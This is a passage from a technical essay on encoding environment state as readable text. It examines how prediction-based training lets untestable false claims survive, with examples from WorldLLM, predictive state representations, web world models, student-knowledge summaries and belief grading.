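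It is less clear that the assumption was false. The discussion of failures says the simulator places items at random, but the appendix on the environment describes placements that would be plausible in the real world. If the appendix is right, looking for food in the kitchen was sensible. Bob also expressed uncertainty, writing only that the kitchen "might yield a higher chance" of finding the objects. The agents could check the assumption by going to the kitchen, whereas an equally natural assumption about a room that nobody can enter would stay in the belief for good.

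### WorldLLM and searching without a prior

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system that searches for text that predicts well, without asking people anything. The texts are general rules about a game rather than descriptions of its current state, but the system also has to choose between texts that predict equally well. In the game, water makes seeds grow into plants, a small baby animal such as a cow needs one plant to grow up, and a large one such as an elephant needs two.

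One language model, the Scientist, proposes a set of rules in English. A second, the Statistician, reads the rules and assigns a probability to what happened after each of 150 recorded actions. The rules' score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A third part, the Experimenter, plays the game to collect new records. In some runs it is a trained program that looks for events the current rules predict badly.

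The system compares each proposal with its current rules. It always accepts a proposal with a higher score, and accepts one whose score is lower by Δ with probability e^(−Δ). Levy and colleagues assume a uniform prior, so no set of rules counts as more plausible than any other before the data. A proposal with the same score as the current rules always replaces them, so the choice between equally scored sets depends on how often the Scientist proposes each one. If only two sets of rules fit the data equally well and the Scientist proposes one of them nine times in ten, the system will hold that one 90% of the time. The algorithm in the paper leaves out a standard correction, the Hastings ratio, which would cancel the Scientist's preference. The system would then hold each set half the time, which would be no better as a guide to which set is true.

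Exact ties are probably rare, because any change in wording shifts the Statistician's probabilities a little. A shift of 0.02 per record adds up to 3 over 150 records, and the system accepts a proposal that is worse by 3 only about 5% of the time. The way a sentence happens to shift these probabilities can therefore determine whether the system keeps it, even if the sentence has no bearing on the game.

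The accepted rules contain falsehoods. One printed set mentions bears, mice and wolves, none of which exist in the game. Another rule in the set states that giving water to a seed or a "gentle creature" such as a cow makes it grow. This is true of seeds but not of cows. However, the game blocks any attempt to give one object to another when nothing would happen, so no record can show water failing to make a cow grow, and no test can reveal the error.

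The rules were still useful. In the runs with the kind of Experimenter that led to the printed set, the correct result of growing a plant was among the model's three most likely predictions 85% of the time, but never when it had no rules. For small and large animals, the figures were 60% and 54%. The rules no longer helped with any of these predictions after the researchers changed the game's wording. Levy and colleagues say they want theories that improve prediction, not correct ones, and they suggest a prior that favors short sets of rules as a next step. A human prior would probably have helped more with the cows, since most people would expect an animal to need food. It might not have helped with the bears, which look odd only to someone who knows which animals are in the game.

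Searching for readable text by its score can also let useless sentences accumulate. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) describes a search for better prompts for a model, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about it saw big similarities to imitative generalization. The abstract on the MATS website says the researchers also explored shortening the resulting prompts by removing distracting and unhelpful instructions that would make them harder to interpret.

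### Unfamiliar subjects

People's expectations about cellars come from having seen some. They have much less experience to draw on when judging an NLA's explanation that a model is weighing two plans, or a description of how a protein folds. If people are also overconfident, the effect compounds with the number of claims. When claims they consider 90% likely are true only 70% of the time, the chance that twenty independent ones are all true is less than 0.1%, rather than 12%.

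A defender of the proposal can reply that people have no better prior than their own considered one. If they learn that a statistical method or a neural network is more accurate on some subject, they can adopt its figures. The history of science also suggests that evidence can correct poor initial judgments, as it did for many people who once found it absurd that continents move. This second reply doesn't apply to inert claims, because the data don't test them and so can't correct a bad prior about them.

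People could still measure how good their judgments are on similar claims that can be checked. The owner of a walled-up cellar might ask them about a hundred cellars that builders are going to open, then count how often the claims they considered 90% likely are true. The result would help the owner decide how far to trust their judgments about the walled-up cellar, to the extent that it resembles the others.

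A description may also be too long for anyone to judge as a whole. Comparing two versions that differ in one sentence is easier, and a search that changes one sentence at a time requires only such comparisons. But the judge may still need to know the rest of the text. For example, "The fridge holds a fresh apple" seems plausible until the judge reads, forty pages later, that nobody has entered the house for years.

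### Searching for what sounds right

A text that convinces a human judge is less likely to be true when the search includes more false texts. Suppose a judge finds a true text convincing 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. If the search considers one true text and nine false ones, about 0.9 true texts and 0.09 false ones will seem convincing on average, so roughly 91% of the convincing texts are true. If it considers one true text and 999 false ones, about ten false texts will seem convincing, and the share that is true drops to about 8%, even though the judge is equally skilled. If the false texts predict as well as the true one, the data can't rule them out.

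The model that imitates the judge adds mistakes of its own. Commenters on *Learning the prior* pointed out that a model could behave well throughout training and still, rarely, give a disastrous answer. If it trains on N answers and fails once in 10N, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a failure. Christiano agreed that the procedure guarantees only good average quality. That guarantee gives little protection during a search, because the search doesn't pick texts at random and may settle on exactly the ones that the model overrates. Asking people about the texts that the search reaches, as in step 3, corrects some of these errors, but not when people themselves find a false text convincing.

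Christiano's main answer is to give the judges help from other models. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to models. In debate, two models argue for different answers to a human judge. The text could then be long enough to fill a library, because the judge would need to read only the few important passages that each debater quoted.

A debater with access to the history could point out that nothing in it mentions a bicycle, and that deleting the sentence from the state description changes no forecast. A person reading only the description couldn't do this. If the game had once printed that a caretaker left a bicycle in the cellar, the other debater could quote the line. The judge's verdict would then depend on the history as well as on how natural the sentence sounds. But when the history contains nothing about the cellar, both debaters can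 offer only general facts about cellars, and an honest debate leaves the probability where it began, at about 30%. The method also requires debate to reward true arguments over persuasive ones, and Christiano wrote in 2020 that it remained to be seen whether debate or amplification would work at all.

He later became less optimistic about compressing a network's knowledge into readable text. In a further comment, he wrote that z might have to look much like the network's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that another researcher, Irving, reached a similar view in 2022. Barnes had already described a version in which z is a neural network with written labels on its parts.

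Those labels can be inert falsehoods too. If someone labels the part that detects snow as a husky detector, the network's outputs stay the same. But a person who traces the connections may notice that this part responds to snow and takes no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur, and can then reject the label. That judgement relies on inspecting the network as well as on knowing what huskies usually look like. To judge the sentence about the bicycle in the same way, someone would have to read the game's files.

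## Whether requiring more coverage exposes false claims

Reading the game's files would show what is in the walled-up cellar, but such files rarely exist outside games. A developer can still require more coverage in two ways. Wider tests make the forecasts depend on more of what a description claims, which exposes many false claims, though not the one about the bicycle. Compulsory questions make every description cover a fixed list of subjects, but they expose false claims only if someone can check the answers, and they may lead the encoder to guess.

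### Longer tests and new commands

Suppose the locked chest is in the kitchen. To see the coin, the player has to walk six moves to the key, take it, walk six moves back, unlock the chest and open it, which takes 15 commands. The table shows when each claim becomes active for a decoder that takes claims literally. The game's designer would have to add the command "break wall".

| Claim | "Look" only | Any single command | Up to 15 commands | Up to 15 commands, with "break wall" |
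|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closed fridge holds an apple | Inert | Active | Active | Active |
| The locked chest holds a silver coin | Inert | Inert | Active | Active |
| The walled-up cellar holds a red bicycle | Inert | Inert | Inert | Active |
| The house is drifting north at a constant speed | Inert | Inert | Inert | Inert |

Longer tests help only if they include the right sequence. With 20 commands available at every step, there are 20¹⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁹) sequences of 15 commands, and random ones will almost never open the chest. A tester who reads the description first can do much better by planning, for each claim, the shortest sequence whose result depends on it.

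Testing new kinds of action can expose errors that longer tests of the same actions would miss. "Every drawer is empty" scored best when players opened only three of the twenty drawers, but it fails once a test includes opening the seventh, which holds a knife. An encoder that reports four coins in the purse and one in the pocket, when there are three and two, predicts the total correctly but fails on a command that counts only the coins in the purse.

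A false claim can be active and still barely lower a system's score. The one that Wang and colleagues planted about a company's cash took only 0.1 points off their best system's score for predictions ten weeks ahead. Requiring every sentence to be active would not help either, because an encoder could add an "if" sentence linking the bicycle to the fridge, as in Church's refutation of Ayer.

### What a complete set of tests settles

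Suppose the tests covered every possible sequence of commands. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) studies systems whose state consists only of forecasts. It defines a test as a sequence of actions and particular observations, such as "open fridge" followed by the sight of an apple. The state is a list of the probabilities that certain tests will succeed, and it is a predictive state representation if that list is enough to work out the probability of every other test.

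In their example, a token sits on one of five squares in a row. "Float" moves it one square left or right at random, except that at either end it may stay where it is. "Float" always prints 0. "Reset" sends the token to the rightmost square and prints 1 if it was already there, and 0 otherwise. The probability that "reset" prints 1 depends on the number of floats since the last reset: it is 1 after none, 0.5 after one or two, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling toward 0.2.

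Two forecasts are enough to describe this state: the probability that "reset" would print 1 now and the probability that it would do so after one more float. If they are 0.5 and 0.5, there has been one float since the last reset, and if they are 0.5 and 0.375, there have been two. A record of the last ten steps is not enough, because after ten floats in a row it no longer includes the last reset.

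Their main theorem limits how many tests the list needs when every other forecast has to be a weighted sum of those in the list. For a system with n hidden states, let uᵢ(t) be the probability that test t succeeds from hidden state i, and bᵢ(h) the probability of that hidden state after history h. Then

P(t | h) = Σᵢ bᵢ(h) uᵢ(t).

Each test t thus has a row of n numbers, u₁(t) to uₙ(t). At most n rows can be linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. If we choose as many independent rows as possible, the row of any other test is a weighted sum of the chosen rows. By the formula, that test's probability is a weighted sum of the chosen tests' probabilities, with the same weights after every history. A list of n tests is therefore always enough. For the token, the method in the proof finds five tests.

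A similar argument shows how many written descriptions are needed when the set of tests is complete. Two histories are equivalent if every test has the same probability after both. Under strict mediation, the encoder must write different descriptions for histories that are not equivalent, because some test distinguishes them, but it can use the same description for equivalent ones. The smallest adequate set therefore has one description for each class of equivalent histories. For machines without randomness, this is the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the late 1950s, which also shows that any two smallest machines differ only in the names of their states.

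Suppose the history in the kitchen example shows whether the fridge holds an apple and whether the chest holds a coin. There are then four classes of history, so the encoder needs four descriptions. They could be four accurate English texts, four texts with the claim about the apple reversed, or the letters A to D. The encoder could also mention the bicycle in all of them. Each version passes every test if the decoder has learned to read it. A complete set of tests therefore determines which histories the encoder must tell apart, but not what its words mean.

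Littman and colleagues write that anyone who knew the outcome of all possible tests would know everything there is to know about the system. This is true if "the system" means only what the available actions can reveal, but that definition excludes the cellar.

Another option is to write only forecasts. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) treats the state as a set of predictions about experiments one can do in the system. The encoder would write "if the player opens the fridge, an apple will appear" instead of "the fridge holds an apple". Every sentence is then testable, and the description can't make any claim about the cellar, true or false. A builder would likewise learn nothing from it about the cables behind the wall.

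### Distant forecasts and actions that nobody took

Ordinary evaluations use short tests and the actions that players happened to take. Wang and colleagues changed both. They compared their structured system, which forecasts from a written description, with a model that forecasts directly from the history. They used ScienceWorld, CEO-Bench and seven text adventures from the Jericho collection. They scored the Jericho forecasts with BLEU, which counts the runs of words that a forecast shares with the real text. All scores are out of 100.

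| Environment | Distance | Directly from the history | Structured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 1 step | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 10 steps | 79.6 | 89.4 |
| CEO-Bench | 1 week | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| CEO-Bench | 10 weeks | 74.8 | 81.7 |
| Jericho | 1 step | 31.3 | 25.5 |
| Jericho | 20 steps | 20.2 | 24.2 |

In ScienceWorld and Jericho, the model with a description did worse than the one without it on short tests but better on long ones. In one adventure, an early passage mentioned an oven in a shack. The forecast started 19 turns later and covered the next ten actions, ending with opening the oven. The model without a description, which worked from the history, predicted a message that there was no oven, while the model with a description correctly predicted a loaf of bread. A description that had dropped the oven might have passed many shorter tests.

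These scores measure forecasts, so they don't show how many false claims the descriptions still contained.

Wang and colleagues also widened the tests during training. The structured system lists the changes at each step, so a program can rebuild the description after every step, have the decoder forecast from it and score the forecast. Rewarding these intermediate forecasts raised the average CEO-Bench score only slightly, from 86.58 to 87.35. It made a clearer difference in a test of actions a company might have taken but didn't.

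For this test, the researchers ran each of 60 simulated companies forward three times for ten weeks. In one run the company spent heavily on growth, in another it cut costs, and in the third it continued without special instructions. Each system saw the actions of one run and forecast its outcome. The researchers measured how much closer the forecast came to that run's outcome than to those of the other two, then subtracted the same figure for Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that did not see the actions. Without this correction, the results are misleading, because between 57% and 65% of every system's forecasts, including those of Chronos-2, were at least as close to the right run as to either of the others.

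The corrected figure was 0.024 and statistically significant for the fully trained structured system, about zero for the version without the intermediate reward, and below zero for both systems that forecast from the history. The first two systems were less than one point apart on the ordinary score, but only the fully trained one made forecasts that detectably followed the company's actions.

In the paper's example, a company starts with $811,000 in cash. After ten weeks, it has $806,608 if it continues as before, $807,803 if it cuts costs and $250,289 if it spends on growth. The structured system forecast $805,080, $806,103 and $595,300 for these three cases. Its last forecast is far too high but in the right direction, whereas Chronos-2 forecast $849,645 in all three cases. Suppose a description of this company claimed its cash would stay near $800,000 whatever it spent. That claim would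 pass in the first two runs and fail badly in the third, but outside a simulation, the company's recorded history would contain only one run.

### Descriptions that must tell two outcomes apart

Websites offer a partial substitute, because different users often reach the same page and then take different actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) merged 2,839 recorded browsing sessions wherever they passed through the same page. This gave 7,730 pages with recorded results for more than one action.

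Their model reads the current page and one action and describes the page that should follow. A second language model, the matching judge, then sees this description and two real pages, one produced by that action and one produced by a different action from the same starting point. The judge doesn't see the starting page, the history or the action, so it has to choose from the description alone. The model earns a point if the judge picks the right page, plus a smaller reward for a valid format.

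After training, the judge chose correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% with WebDreamer, an earlier model that learned to reproduce summaries of the next page. With a model trained on the same data to reproduce the page's full structure, the figure was 47.8%, no better than guessing. The descriptions also worked with two judges not used in training. When an agent used the descriptions to choose among five possible actions, it completed 28.5% of its tasks, compared with 21.8% without them.

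The matching judge penalizes a description that would fit the result of the wrong action. It does not penalize a falsehood that fits both pages equally well. Suppose that the judge weighs the description's fit with page A against its fit with page B, and that a further claim c is independent of the rest of the text. The judge's odds in favor of A are then

[fit of the rest with A × fit of c with A] / [fit of the rest with B × fit of c with B].

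If c fits both pages equally well, it cancels out and doesn't affect the reward. The red bicycle fits both equally well because opening the fridge or the oven doesn't change what is in the cellar.

The judge can still choose the right page when the description contains a claim that contradicts it. Suppose that A, the right page, shows an open fridge with an apple in it and B shows an open oven. The description "the fridge is open and holds a pear" is wrong about the fruit, but the judge will still choose A because only A shows an open fridge. The model would lose a point for the pear only if B showed an open fridge with a pear in it. How many false claims the judge can detect therefore depends on which alternatives it is given. The researchers acknowledge that their records don't include every action a user could have taken, and that agreement with a language model is only a proxy.

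### When every question needs an answer

Even when tests cover more subjects, the encoder can still omit a subject from its description. A length penalty rewards such omissions, which are a problem for, say, a builder who needs to know about cables. Requiring the encoder to answer set questions prevents them, but it may not have the information to answer correctly.

Suppose that every description must state whether there is a bicycle in the cellar, and that the encoder considers "no" 70% likely. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "unknown" both earn nothing, guessing is always the better choice, even for an answer that is only 5% likely. If a wrong answer instead costs w points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

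p − (1 − p)w.

This is above zero only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). With w = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the encoder does better to write "unknown" when p is below that.

Asking for a probability would be more informative. Let q be the stated probability of a bicycle, and let the penalty be (1 − q)² if there is a bicycle and q² if there isn't. If the encoder's own estimate is 0.3, the expected penalty under that estimate is 0.21 for writing 0.3, 0.30 for writing 0 and 0.70 for writing 1. Statisticians call such a score proper because stating the actual estimate gives the best expected result.

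Each of these rules requires someone to check the cellar, but only in some houses. Suppose that builders open a random 5% of cellars and the encoder can't predict which ones. All the average rewards shrink to a twentieth, but their order stays the same. With w = 3, a guess that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.01, so "unknown" is still better. If nobody opens any cellar, a guess and "unknown" earn the same, and the choice between them depends on what the language model tends to write. Rewarding "unknown" without checking doesn't solve this, because the encoder would then write it even when it could give the right answer.

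### Summaries of what a student knows

In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Antonin Berthon and Mihaela van der Schaar had an encoder summarize a student's past answers and a decoder predict, from the summary alone, whether the student would get other questions right. Their general formula for the reward combines the accuracy of these predictions with a length penalty and an optional term for structure. That term can, for example, require a section on misconceptions, which teachers have good reason to ask about.

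To know which claims were true, the researchers created 2,000 artificial students who answer arithmetic questions. A student who has mastered a skill answers correctly unless a misconception applies, and a student who hasn't mastered it always answers incorrectly. So if a student can't divide, the misconception "always rounds division results down" doesn't change any answers. If a description had to list all misconceptions, its claim about this one would be a guess.

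GPT-5 compared the encoders' summaries of 200 students with the truth, without being told which encoder wrote each one. GPT-5 was also one of the encoders, and it found the most real misconceptions and invented the fewest. The Gemma 3 models found more real misconceptions than the Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o models but also invented more. The table gives the counts for student 1585, who has mastered all four operations but has four misconceptions.

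| Encoder | Clearly stated | Hinted at | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 7B produced no false positives because it mostly listed questions that the student had answered correctly. A low count of false positives therefore indicates a good summary only if the detection rate is also high.

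These results do not show that a compulsory section causes false positives, because the comparison varied the model, not the requirement. In another experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded the encoder for using the word "misconception". The share of summaries containing it rose from less than 80% to more than 95% within a few training steps, but the researchers did not count how many of the misconceptions were false. In a test group from the same data, about 11% of students had no misconceptions. If the proportion was similar here, more than half of those students got a summary containing the word. Those summaries may still be accurate, since "the student has no misconceptions" also earns the reward. Settling the question would require training the same encoder with and without the requirement and counting the false claims in each case.

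Training only for accurate forecasts did not eliminate invented misconceptions. For students with three or more misconceptions, forecast accuracy rose from 74% to 82%, but neither the detection rate nor the number of invented misconceptions changed significantly.

An encoder trained in this way, without a compulsory section, wrote the summary of student 1474. This student has mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division. The student also fails any operation involving 6, forgets to carry in addition and fails with negative numbers. The summary correctly reports the trouble with division, negative results and multiplying by 6. It doesn't mention carrying, wrongly suggests a difficulty with 7, and calls subtraction a weakness.

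The student's answers show where that last error came from. There are 256 possible subtraction questions, each using two numbers from 0 to 15. The student gets the 120 with negative results wrong, along with another 16 that involve a 6. If all questions are equally likely, that is an error rate of 53%. The word "weakness" fits these results but is wrong about the skill. The summary makes the opposite mistake when it praises the student's addition. The student has the skill but gets 92 of the 256 possible additions wrong, or 36%, because of forgotten carries and sixes.

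More test questions would not necessarily expose the false claim about subtraction. A decoder that relied on the claim would predict a wrong answer to 12 − 5, which the student gets right, and the score would fall. But the summary adds that the errors occur "especially with negative results". A decoder that relied only on this detail would predict 240 of the 256 answers correctly, and the general claim would not affect its predictions. If the encoder had to answer two separate questions, one about whether the student has mastered subtraction and one about the exceptions, it could at least not blend the two. But predictions that depend only on the exceptions would still not test the answer about mastery.

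### Grading a belief by what it preserves

In *ABBEL*, the encoder in effect has to answer a question about the past, namely what the agent has just observed. A method called belief grading scores each new version of the agent's written belief. Let b be the old belief, a the action, o the observation that followed and b′ the new belief. The grade is

log p(o | b, a, b′),

where p is the probability that the same language model gives to the text of the observation. A new belief that leaves out what the agent has just learned gets a low grade, even if the information won't matter until many steps later.

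By Bayes' theorem, two candidate beliefs differ in their grades by exactly as much as they differ in

log p(b′ | b, a, o) − log p(b′ | b, a).

Text therefore raises the grade if the observation makes the text more likely. If a sentence about a bicycle is equally likely with and without the observation, the two terms cancel and the grade doesn't change. A false memory of an earlier turn can also leave the grade unchanged, because the grade covers only the latest observation. Such false memories appeared in beliefs that DeepSeek R1 wrote while playing Mastermind.

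They tested the method on a coding task in which the agent can ask a simulated user up to ten questions before it writes a short program. Ten hidden tests then check the program.

| Agent | Hidden tests passed | Programs passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| Written belief | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| Written belief, with grading | 47.9% | 35.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, grading cut the gap to the agent with the full history from 21% to 8%. In the detailed results, the gap fell from 12% to 8% for tests passed and from 20% to 9% for fully working programs, so the introduction's figures seem to combine the two measures. The improvement in tests passed is small enough that it could be noise, but the improvement in working programs is less likely to be. Beliefs also grew longer with grading, as expected if agents kept more of what they had learned.

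For Combination Lock, a guessing game with a secret three-character code, the researchers used a stricter grader. A program worked out from the history which characters were still possible in each position, and a belief earned a point only if it listed exactly those, so additions were penalized as well as omissions. The average number of wrong guesses fell from 10.8 to 9.0, slightly fewer than the 9.7 made by agents that saw the full history. The grader checks whether the history supports a belief's claims about the secret code, but it can't check whether those claims are correct. Such a check is possible in this game because the rules determine exactly what follows from the history.

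### What only inspection can reach

The grader for Combination Lock checks claims directly, so it can catch a false claim even if no forecast fails. *MEMWM* (2026) introduces a more general score of this kind, which extracts the facts from a predicted state and compares them one by one with the facts in the true state. In one of the paper's examples, a kitchen has a clean mug on the countertop and an apple inside a closed fridge. A prediction that swaps the mug and the apple contains the same words as the true text, so a score that counts matching words is still perfect. If the text contains five facts, the swap makes two of them wrong, and the comparison of facts gives 0.6.

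Such a comparison covers only what is in the record it uses. *MEMWM* uses the text that the environment returns, which won't mention a walled-up cellar. An inspector with the game's full record could also check the claim about the bicycle.

Where there is no such record, people can inspect a random sample of claims, which prediction tests don't provide. If they draw 60 claims at random from a large set of descriptions, inert claims included, and all 60 are true, the share of false claims is probably below 5%. If the share were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 true claims would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

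An inspector can also add information that is missing from the history. Berthon and van der Schaar removed all questions about one of the four operations from the students' records, then added one sentence to each summary stating whether the student had mastered it. The added sentences raised forecast accuracy from 74.9% to 79.1%.

Some claims, such as the one about the drifting house, cannot be tested even then. An inspector may also come too late to check a claim, such as that a visitor once stood in the kitchen and left no trace. Some tests also prevent others. For example, a player with a single match can strike it or drop it in water. After the match has been in the water, nobody can check the claim that it would have lit, unless the game allows a restart from just before the player dropped it.
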